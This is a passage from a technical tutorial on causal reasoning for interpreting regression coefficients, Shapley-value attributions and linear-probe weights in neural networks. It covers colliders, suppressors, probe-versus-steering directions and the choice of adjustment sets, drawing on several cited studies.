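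In the body-mass example, the Shapley value of high BMI changes sign when we set the blood measurements by intervention. The ordinary Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to the term for BMI alone, 1/6 to each of the two terms for BMI with one blood measurement, and 1/3 to the term for BMI with both. The term for high BMI alone is positive, but the blood measurements are colliders, and the terms that include them make the total negative. Neither measurement affects BMI or diabetes, so when we set them by intervention, all four terms equal the score for BMI alone and the total is correctly positive.

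The test on 3,000 random linear systems showed that interventions remove collider bias from coefficients. It was narrower than a test of full cc-Shapley values, because it used only one of each system's eight features as context. On the other hand, Martin and Haufe used an algorithm to recover the graphs from the data, which had non-normal noise, instead of supplying the true graphs.

Martin and Haufe's one real dataset records each protein's level in single cells as one of three categories. They predicted the protein PKA from seven others, using a published causal graph. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC went with slightly more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This fits the graph, in which several colliders connect PKC to PKA. But nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, and Martin and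 Haufe computed both kinds of Shapley value on samples from a model they had fitted using the graph. The result therefore shows how much the choice of method matters, but it doesn't test whether the graph is right.

The method's main limitation is that it needs a causal graph, and it assumes that no common causes are missing from that graph. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features, from 448 combinations of feature and context for seven features to more than 10 million for 20. The variables must have a fixed meaning, so the method does not apply directly to the pixels of an image.

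Even with the right graph, cc-Shapley values are not causal effects. If the features are tutoring and the award, tutoring gets 1.5 per unit, because the method conditions on tutoring and so includes the influence of motivation. This is closer to the total effect of 1 than the regression coefficient of −0.29 is. The award also gets a large score because it is informative about exam results.

### Other causal versions

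Several other versions of the Shapley value use a causal graph. Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, set every feature in S by intervention and record the average outcome. Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues in 2020, observe the features but add them only in causal order, with causes before effects. For tutoring and motivation, the versions give these scores:

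| Version | Tutoring | Motivation | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | X | Z | How the model uses each input |
| Conditional | 1.25X − 0.5Z | 1.5Z − 0.25X | What each feature tells us about the prediction |
| do-Shapley | X − 0.5Z | 1.5Z | What setting each feature does to the outcome |
| Asymmetric | X − Z | 2Z | What each feature adds once we know its causes |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25X − 0.5Z | 1.5Z | What each feature tells us about the outcome when we set the others |

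The total effect of motivation is 2, and its effect with tutoring held fixed is 1. Do-Shapley averages the two and gives 1.5, so even a score built entirely from interventions can combine two different effects. The asymmetric version gives motivation its total effect of 2 here, but only because motivation has no back-door paths.

Causal Shapley values (Heskes and colleagues, 2020) are like do-Shapley values but measure effects on the model's output instead of the outcome. In the breakfast example, do-Shapley gives zero to both carbohydrate and glucose because neither affects diabetes. Causal Shapley gives carbohydrate a negative score for large breakfasts, which Martin and Haufe count as a mistake. It would be a mistake if the score described diabetes, but it correctly describes the model, whose predicted risk falls if we enter a larger breakfast with the same glucose reading.

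Asymmetric values handle the breakfast example well when we apply them to the outcome. Martin and Haufe object to how these values treat indirect symptoms. If a disease affects one measurement, which then affects another, the second measurement gets no credit because it adds no information to the first. A cause that acts through a mediator does get credit. Whether giving the second measurement no credit is a fault depends on the use. A doctor deciding whether to order both tests would want the second to score zero, but a doctor who can order only the second would want to know that it is informative.

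### Scoring one feature at a time

A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to score each feature by E[Y | Xⱼ] − E[Y], the change in the expected outcome when we learn that feature alone. This score requires no graph, and it is zero for breakfast and any other suppressor that is unrelated to the outcome.

This approach fails when features matter only in combination, like the two coins in the earlier XOR example. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let Y = X₁·X₂. Each feature alone has a score of zero. The ordinary Shapley value gives each feature half of Y, and cc-Shapley does the same because neither feature has a cause. Martin and Haufe make this point with values of 0 and 1, but each feature alone then has a nonzero score, because learning that X₁ is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

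Single-feature scores also include all confounding. In the brand example, the slope of sales on price alone is the effect of price plus 0.4. If a one-unit price rise lowered sales by 0.4, price would get a score of zero despite its real effect. In the tutoring data, the award would again rank first. Single-feature scores are a reasonable check on a surprising Shapley value. A change of sign may point to a collider, but confounding or a real interaction can also change the sign.

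### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues try to remove suppressors from explanations of complex models without using a graph. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model around one case, such as the one LIME produces by perturbing the inputs and fitting a regression to the model's outputs. PatternLocal then replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between the feature and the approximation's output in nearby training data, divided by the variance of that output.

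In the earlier suppressor example, x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal but only x₁ covaries with it, so PatternLocal changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 1 and 0.

Gjølbye and colleagues also give a nonlinear example in which the label depends on the product of two signals and a third feature contains only noise. They prove that PatternLocal gives the noise feature a score of zero, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole population. In a very small neighbourhood, features vary almost independently, and the scores return to the original weights. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features are related, but narrow enough for a linear approximation to work.

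PatternLocal was tested on 40,000 synthetic images of simple shapes in noise, where the pixels that mattered were known. It did better than the other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving shapes and correlated noise, however, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better.

A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the greatest possible distance, so lower is better.

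| Method | All regions | Only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.158 |

PatternLocal is best only when we ignore all but the highest scores. Even then, 83% of its importance falls outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel as the image changes from a reference to the real one. Gjølbye and colleagues reasonably argue that people look mainly at the highlighted regions, but they also tuned each method's settings using the true lesion locations, which a doctor would not have.

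### Watermarks and brightness

Attributions are useful for auditing a model only if they change when the model uses different information. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained neural networks on three versions of the photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to identify dogs. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third, none did.

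The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. But five popular attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variance in the area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3%. Including networks that had never seen a watermark raised the share explained by training to between 8 and 31%, mostly because the methods gave the watermarked area even more importance for those networks.

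A network trained on balanced data may use the watermark because it has to remove it to classify the animal, so an attribution method that gives the watermark high importance is not necessarily wrong about what the network uses. For the same reason, a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network uses it to identify dogs.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the number code for colour, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures looked the same, and the networks performed about as well. But GradientSHAP and one other method now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. The linear formula bⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) suggests why. Many implementations use zero instead of the average as the reference value, so a pixel with a high value gets a large score even if its weight is modest. In another experiment, with photographs of animals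 and vehicles, four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter images, regardless of what the networks had learned.

### Predicting the performance of language models

Researchers also use attributions to study what makes language models perform well. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the architecture, amount of training text and mix of sources for 92 open models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. Few developers publish their training data, so the researchers also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and measured features such as the share that resembled web pages. They then trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

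Adding the other features to the number of parameters and the amount of training text reduced the average prediction error by about 3% on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and by 28% on Lambada, which tests predicting a passage's last word. Shapley values linked a larger share of computer code in training to better performance on programming tasks and worse performance on language tasks, and 15 to 25% code was a compromise between the two. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects on the predictions.

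These findings are about predictive relevance and model use. For someone choosing how to train a model, several of the predictors are bad controls. The training data affect what a model learns, which affects both its benchmark scores and the text it generates. Generated text is therefore a consequence of a mediator, and including it can reduce the importance attributed to the training data. The number of parameters mediates the effect of the number and width of a model's layers. The shares of code, web pages, books and other sources must also add up to 100%, so nobody can raise the share of code while holding all the others fixed.

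Release date is a likely confounder, because newer models tend to differ in architecture, data and training methods together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such time effects, and also that developers choose which models to release. If that choice depends on performance, analyzing only released models conditions on an effect of the outcome. Suppose a design choice and some unrecorded advantage each add one point to a model's score, and each occurs independently in half of all models. If developers release only models with at least one point, released models with the design choice average 1.5 points and those without it average 1. The design choice appears to add half a point instead of one, because models without it are released only if they have the other advantage.

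Liu and colleagues checked for publication bias by testing whether less precise estimates of an architecture's benefit tended to be larger. After correction, three common choices had small benefits of 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. But all the estimates came from released models, so this check could not detect the problem in the example.

Training new models avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixes of data and found that about 8% code was best for language tasks alone, while 15 to 25% was best for balancing language tasks with programming. These results are in line with the Shapley values. The result for web text was less clear. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the share of web text rose, but a more sensitive measure of error was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Each run was short, at 10 billion tokens (word fragments),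 so the results are better evidence about small models early in training than about the largest models in the sample.

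## Weights of linear probes in neural networks

Feature attributions score a model's inputs, but researchers also study a neural network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. They often use a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a concept from these activations. For example, we could run a language model on a thousand restaurant reviews, record one layer's activations after the last word of each review, and use them to fit a regression that predicts whether the review is positive. The probe's weights, one per activation, define a direction in the space of possible activations. Even if the probe works on new reviews, this direction may not be the network's representation of positive sentiment. Some researchers also add such a direction to the activations to change what the network writes, which they call steering.

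The causal graph gives reasons to doubt this reading. A review's sentiment helps to cause the activations, and so do its topic, its length and everything else about the text. The activations then cause the output:

sentiment → activations → output

other features of the text → activations

The probe therefore regresses a cause on its effects, as the diabetes test did with blood glucose. An activation that responds to both sentiment and length is a collider. When the regression includes it, an activation that responds only to length can get a large weight, for the same reason that the size of a patient's breakfast did.

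### Three separate questions

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can we read the concept from the activations? | A probe's accuracy on new texts |
| How do the activations move when the concept changes? | The difference in activations between texts that differ only in the concept |
| Does the output depend on a given direction? | The change in output when we move the activations along that direction |

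A probe's ability to read a concept from a network's activations shows predictive relevance. How the concept affects the activations and how the activations affect the output are questions of causal relevance, about different arrows in the graph. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it, and a probe for gender would still work well.

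### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a forward model, which describes how a signal appears in the measurements, from a backward model, which recovers the signal from the measurements. The weights of a linear backward model form a filter, w, which has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and a single weight can serve either purpose. The forward model's pattern gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each measurement.

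Their main example has two channels and two conditions. The first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, and the second averages 0 in both. Within each condition, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, although the second carries no information about the condition on its own. Including it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. Part of its large weight is due to its smaller scale, but if the channels were standardised, it would still have 43% of the first channel's weight.

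To get the pattern, we multiply the filter by Σ, the covariance matrix of the measurements. If the conditions are equally common, the overall variance of the first channel is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, and the entries of Σw are

3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The pattern correctly shows the signal in the first channel only. Each entry is the covariance between a channel and the classifier's score. PatternLocal uses the same covariance to correct explanations near a single case. If the channels were uncorrelated, each entry would be the weight times that channel's variance, so the weights would at least have the right signs and zeros. Haufe and colleagues write that channels are hardly ever uncorrelated in real brain recordings.

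The same problem arises when the measurements come from different times. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, a classifier detects the brain's response to a stimulus by comparing activity before and after it. The earlier activity may get a large weight because it supplies the baseline, although the stimulus cannot have affected it. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* warns against interpreting backward weights physiologically because they map in the "acausal direction", from neural response to stimulus. It recommends converting them to a forward model before interpreting them.

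### Why the pattern is a difference of averages

The pattern has a simple form for a concept that is either present or absent. Let π be the share of texts with the concept and Δμ the difference between the average activations with and without it. Suppose the activations have the same covariance matrix, Σ_W, in both groups of texts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) state the result for language models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, and we can derive it in three steps.

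1. Along a direction w, the two classes differ by wᵀΔμ on average, and the variance within each class is wᵀΣ_W w. The best linear discriminant maximises the squared difference divided by this variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, up to scale.
2. Over all texts, the activations vary within the classes and also because the class averages differ. Their covariance matrix is Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.
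3. Multiplying the two gives Σw = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ]Δμ.

The expression in brackets is a single positive number, so the pattern is proportional to Δμ.

A probe fitted by least squares doesn't need the assumption of equal covariances. In the normal equations, Σw equals the covariance between the activations and the label, which is π(1 − π)Δμ for a label of 0 or 1. Converting such a probe to a pattern therefore gives the same direction as subtracting one class's average activations from the other's, which doesn't require a probe.

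This follows from algebra, so it holds regardless of the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. The mean difference describes how the activations differ between two groups of texts, but it does not establish whether the concept caused the difference.

### How far the weights are from the pattern

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared the two in 150 probes. They had two language models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and recorded the activations at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each set of activations into a second run, in which the same model answered the question directly, and labelled the set by whether that answer was correct. For each task, they trained a penalised logistic probe at three layers of each model to predict this label.

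The table gives median cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For the last two rows, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions.

| Comparison | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
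| Two versions of the weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Two versions of the pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the weights point far from the direction in which the two classes differ. The match between the pattern and the mean difference is less informative. It is exact by construction for least squares, and the result shows that it nearly holds for penalised logistic probes too. The label here is also unusual in being an effect of the activations rather than a cause, so the match cannot be evidence that a concept in the text moves the activations along the pattern.

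The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen at each model's main layer. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used averages instead of weights to build a steering direction for each question. Turning the last activations of the direct prompt to point along this direction raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. However, they needed the correct answers to sort the activations, so these directions may partly contain the answers. One probe could sort the activations for a whole task, but when they steered with the average direction over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% in LLaMA and 50% in Qwen, no better than without steering.

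Weights also varied more than mean differences in a study of sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on the same topics. They divided the topics in half and estimated a direction from each half. Mean differences agreed better across the halves than probe weights did in all 23 combinations of model, language and method they could compare. But even a mean difference can be unstable when a probe works. For one small model on Yoruba messages, the mean differences from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.10, while a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of new messages correctly.

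### The best direction for reading and for steering

If the output responds to a concept along the mean difference, moving the activations along the probe's weights affects the output much less than moving them the same distance along the mean difference. Suppose the next layer uses only the first of the two channels above. Moving the activations one unit in the direction of the mean difference, (1, 0), changes that channel by 1. Moving them one unit in the direction of the weights, (1, 2)/√5, changes it by only 0.45.

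Sadeghi and Becker tested this with truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They built a range of directions,

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1.

With a small λ, the direction fully accounts for how activations vary together, as a good detector should. As λ grows, the direction turns towards the difference between the class means. The experiment measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of an activation within a class. It tested how well each direction separated the classes and how much adding it to the activations changed the model's behaviour. To make the comparison fair, each direction was scaled so that adding it had the same side effect on the model's predictions for neutral sentences.

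Reading worked best near λ = τ, where AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. The next table gives the steering effect divided by that of the mean difference.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
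| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

In all six rows, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions, and the two ranges did not overlap. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test at ten depths in each model. The best steering directions lay at or beyond the best reading directions in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

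Movement along the mean difference explains much of this. Near λ = τ, the directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed only a slightly harder push. Assuming that only movement along the mean difference matters, Sadeghi and Becker predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference on new reviews, so other components of the push also had an effect.

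That advantage depended on the texts. The probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, dropping an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the mean difference by two thirds, and an intermediate direction then worked 1.87 times as well. The best directions for reading and steering still differed in every case, but no fixed rule gave the best one for steering.

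The gap was also smaller for a third concept, whether the model could answer a factual question correctly. The probe's direction made LLaMA say "I don't know" less often than the mean difference did, but the two worked about equally well in Qwen and Gemma. The labels came from each model's own answers, which the activations help cause. This may partly explain the smaller gap, because a regression on causes is more likely to give weights that match effects, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test this.

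### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

A probe's weights can fail for another reason, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 names of people born in the twentieth century and recorded 4,096 activations at the end of each name. They then compared three ways of finding a direction for birth year:

- Ordinary least squares, with no penalty.
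- Ridge regression, with the penalty that gave the best results in the intervention described below.
- Distributed alignment search, which ignores prediction and adjusts a direction until interventions along it have the desired effect.

Each test of a direction used two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. The first person's position along the direction was replaced with the second person's, and the rest of the activations were left unchanged. If the direction mattered to the model, its predicted birth decade should have moved to the 1980s. The error is the squared difference, in decades, between the prediction and the second person's true birth decade. Without the replacement, the error is 13.7.

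| Method | Variance in birth year explained | Error after intervention | Standard deviation along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 93% | 13.7 | 0.14 |
| Ridge | 75% | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Distributed alignment search | 31% | 6.4 | 2.9 |

The least-squares probe predicted birth year best, but intervening along its direction achieved nothing. Intervening along the ridge regression direction roughly halved the error. That direction was 26 degrees from the one that distributed alignment search found, compared with 85 degrees for least squares. Control was still far from complete, since an error of 7.1 means the prediction was typically off by more than two and a half decades.

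The 93% applies only to the names that the researchers used to fit the probe. When they held out a fifth of the names, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on the held-out names. The ridge probe's error was 0.28. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. An ordinary check on new data would therefore have exposed the problem here.

Accuracy on held-out cases does not always show whether steering along a probe's directions will have an effect. Emneby and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The least-squares probe predicted held-out cases about eleven times as accurately as a ridge probe, but steering along the least-squares probe's directions had almost no effect.

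### Why least squares prefers quiet directions

We can describe all the variation in the activations with principal components, which are directions that are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's weight on each component then depends on that component alone:

weight = covariance with birth year / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of names and λ is now the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. A component that has nothing to do with birth year will still have a small covariance with it by chance. With birth year scaled to variance 1, this covariance is typically σ/√n, where σ is the component's standard deviation. Dividing by the variance gives a least-squares weight of 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

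The three invented components below use the study's sample size of 8,000 and ridge penalty of 10,000. The useful component has a correlation of 0.3 with birth year, and the other two covary with birth year only by chance, each by a typical amount.

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, unrelated | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
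| Useful | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Loud, unrelated | 160 | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Least squares gives the low-variance component more than seven times the weight of the useful one. Ridge regression adds 1.25 to every variance, which reduces the low-variance component's weight to almost zero and the useful one's by about a quarter. In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero, so most of the components could have been unrelated to birth year.

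This differs from suppression, although both can give large weights to components that vary little. A suppressor cancels noise that is present in another activation, so its weight remains however much data we collect, and it improves predictions for new cases. The quiet component's weight arises by chance in the sample. It shrinks as the sample grows, may change sign in a new sample, and makes new predictions worse. Chance cannot explain the small transformer's result, however, because in the main analysis Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. Some small but real covariance must have received a huge weight there, and they do not identify its source.

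Ridge also connects the filter to the pattern. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, and so to the mean difference for a two-class concept. For two classes, ridge produces the same range of directions as Sadeghi and Becker's. In Llama-2-7B, increasing the penalty reduced the intervention error up to a point and then raised it again. The loud component in the table may explain the rise, since its chance covariance is three times that of the useful component. The model's real activations include a component this loud, which the best ridge direction largely ignored.

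Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its results under intervention. They point out that their theory explains why least squares fails but does not guarantee that ridge will succeed. It also covers only continuous targets, such as birth year, while most probes used in practice are logistic.

### When the mean difference carries other concepts

A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of texts. Suppose that positive sentiment moves two activations by (1, 0), that ten extra words move them by (0, 3), and that positive reviews are ten words longer on average than negative ones. The mean difference is then (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the direction for length. Collecting more reviews would make the estimate of this direction more precise without removing the effect of length.

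In one model's second layer, Said and colleagues found that the mean differences for Yoruba sentiment from separate topics agreed closely, with a cosine of 0.94. But the sentiment direction also had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. They excluded such layers from their main results, which addresses confounding by length but not by other differences between the messages.

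To learn how a concept affects an activation, we can regress the activation on the concept, the same direction as the causal arrow in the graph. We can then control for length, topic and other confounders, but should leave out the network's other activations because the concept affects them too.

A better solution is to change the concept while keeping the rest of the input the same. Fel and colleagues did this to find a direction for the background of a photograph. They placed each of 64 birds on both land and water and averaged the differences in activations. The bird is the same in both pictures, so it cannot confound the result. They write that the mean difference estimates the right direction when other factors are controlled and the activations move along a fixed direction as the concept changes.

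### What an intervention tests

Changing the activations is a direct test of the arrow from activations to output, but the result depends on the size of the change. Emneby and colleagues swapped values between real people, so the size of each change depended on how much people differ along the chosen direction. People differ about 14 times less along the least-squares direction than along the ridge direction. The swap therefore shows that natural variation along the least-squares direction has no visible effect on the output, but a much larger change might have one. Larger changes, however, can produce activations that never occur naturally and trigger computations that the network does not normally use.

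Steering in almost any direction may also change the output. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know". On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Without this comparison, we would credit the concept with some changes that any disturbance would have caused.

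A network may still use a concept even if changing the probe's direction does not affect the output. It may carry the same information along another direction, at another word or in a later layer. In a causal graph, changing one direction at one layer changes only one mediator, and the concept can still affect the output through the others.

### What we can conclude from the weights

According to Haufe and colleagues, if both channels in a two-channel classifier have nonzero weights, we can conclude only that at least one of them contains the signal. The weights do not show which one, and their signs do not show whether a channel rises or falls with the signal.

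A weight of zero does not show that an activation is unimportant. If one activation is a noisier copy of another, the best probe gives the copy a weight of zero, even though the copy changes just as much as the original when the concept changes. The network's output could depend on either activation, both or neither.

If the probe also works on new texts, the concept can be read from this layer, and we can use the weights to detect it. How well they detect it still depends on other features of the text, such as length. A weight that cancels the influence of length works only if length affects the activations as it did in the training texts. A probe trained on short reviews may therefore fail on long ones, even if the network responds to sentiment in the same way in both.

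## What must be known about the graph, and what to do when it is uncertain

Before reading a coefficient as an effect, an analyst needs answers to five questions:

1. Does the outcome affect the variable?
2. Which of the other predictors does the variable affect?
3. Which common causes of the variable and the outcome are missing from the regression?
4. Is any control a common effect, or a consequence of one?
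5. How did the cases get into the sample?

In the tutoring example, regressing the score on tutoring and motivation gives tutoring a coefficient of 1, which is its total effect. Each row below shows what happens when the answer to one question is unfavourable. The last row assumes normally distributed noise.

| Problem | Regression | Coefficient | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome affects the variable | Score on award | 0.62 for the award | 0 |
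| The variable affects another predictor | Score on tutoring, motivation and practice | 0 for tutoring | 1 |
| A common cause is missing | Score on tutoring | 1.5 for tutoring | 1 |
| A control is a common effect | Score on tutoring, motivation and award | −0.33 for tutoring | 1 |
| The sample is selective | Score on tutoring and motivation, only students with above-average awards | 0.67 for tutoring | 1 |

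If the outcome affects the variable, the variable's effect on the outcome is zero, because a causal graph has no cycles. The coefficient is then useful only for prediction. If the variable affects another predictor, the coefficient is at best a direct effect.

Omitting a common cause of the variable and the outcome biases the coefficient, and the direction of the bias is often easier to guess than its size. If the omitted cause raises both, the coefficient is too high but still gives an upper limit on the effect. Controlling for a common effect of the two can give the coefficient the wrong sign, and the usual remedy is to drop that control.

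Dropping a control does not help when the sample is selective. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) studies disparities in who gets listed for a liver transplant. It adds selection to the graph as a variable, so that the analyst can look for controls that correct for selection bias.

Timing often answers the first two questions. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026), a guide for health researchers, recommends checking that all predictors were measured before the treatment. However, *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* points out that the relevant time is when a variable took its value, not when someone recorded it. For example, a person's date of birth precedes the treatment even if it was collected afterward.

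### Why part of the graph is often enough

In 2011, Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed controlling for every variable that precedes the treatment and affects the treatment, the outcome or both. The analyst only has to judge whether each variable affects the treatment and whether it affects the outcome. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) summarises their result: if any subset of the recorded variables is a valid adjustment set, the set chosen by this rule is too. With ten candidate controls, the rule takes 20 judgements, and the analyst can ignore the 45 possible arrows between the controls.

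The rule excludes the collider in M-bias, because that variable affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. It would include the random vouchers from the earlier example, even though adjusting for them amplifies the bias from unrecorded ambition. This does not contradict the result, because no set of recorded variables is valid in that example.

*Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) presents an algorithm that looks for an adjustment set using only the structure around the treatment and the outcome. The algorithm allows for hidden common causes and does not assume that the candidate controls precede the treatment.

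### Comparing rival graphs

Researchers who disagree about controls usually disagree about a few arrows. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* proposes drawing a separate graph for each position:

1. Fix the arrows that everyone accepts.
2. For each disputed control, list the roles that someone could defend, such as confounder or mediator.
3. Draw a graph for each coherent combination of roles, including one that a critic of the finding would draw.
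4. Find the adjustment sets for each graph, run those regressions and compare the estimates.

One of its applications is the wage premium for jobs covered by a union contract. Occupation and industry are confounders if workers choose them first and they affect both union coverage and pay, but they are mediators if union coverage affects which jobs workers move into later. The table gives the estimated premium in log wages for 595 American workers in 1982. Every regression includes education, experience and the other agreed confounders.

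| Which comes before union coverage? | Disputed controls | Estimated premium |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation and industry | Both | 0.103 to 0.105 |
| Neither | None | 0.071 to 0.073 |
| Occupation only | Occupation | 0.106 |
| Industry only | Industry | 0.066 |

All of these estimates are positive and statistically significant, and correspond to wages about 7 to 11% higher. The dispute therefore affects the size of the premium but not its sign. In contrast, running all 768 possible regressions without a graph produced negative estimates 22% of the time. The negative estimates came from regressions that controlled for job characteristics but not schooling, a combination that none of the graphs allows.

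The paper also considers a graph in which a worker's occupation before joining a union affects both coverage and pay, while coverage affects the worker's later occupation. The data contain only the later occupation, so this graph has no adjustment set. The finding of a positive premium depends on rejecting this graph. The paper describes the disputed arrows as hypotheses rather than established mechanisms.

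Automatic variable selection cannot settle such disputes. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.5, two selection methods kept a mediator in all 300 runs, and their estimates were too low by 0.42 on average. When one of the methods could choose only among the controls that the correct graph allowed, its average error was 0.001.

### Testing the independences that a graph implies

A graph's missing arrows can be tested. The five variables in the tutoring example form ten pairs, and arrows join six of those pairs. Each of the four missing arrows implies a coefficient of zero in some regression.

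| No arrow between | Regression | Coefficient that should be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and score | Score on tutoring, motivation and practice | Tutoring |
| Motivation and practice | Practice on tutoring and motivation | Motivation |
| Motivation and award | Award on tutoring, score and motivation | Motivation |
| Practice and award | Award on tutoring, score and practice | Practice |

A clearly nonzero coefficient does not show which part of the graph is wrong. If tutoring had a nonzero coefficient in the first regression, tutoring might affect the score directly, or practice and the score might have a hidden common cause.

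Passing the tests is weaker evidence, especially in a small sample. If tutoring had a direct effect of 0.2, the first test would detect it only about 30% of the time with 100 students.

### Bounding the effect over equivalent graphs

When several graphs fit equally well, as in the earlier example with the reversed arrow, an analyst can calculate the effect under each of them. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, introduced a method for this called IDA, which has three steps:

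1. Use the independences in the data to find all the graphs that fit them.
2. For each graph, regress the outcome on the variable of interest, controlling for that variable's direct causes. If the outcome is one of those causes, the effect is zero.
3. Collect the results. The smallest and largest are bounds on the effect.

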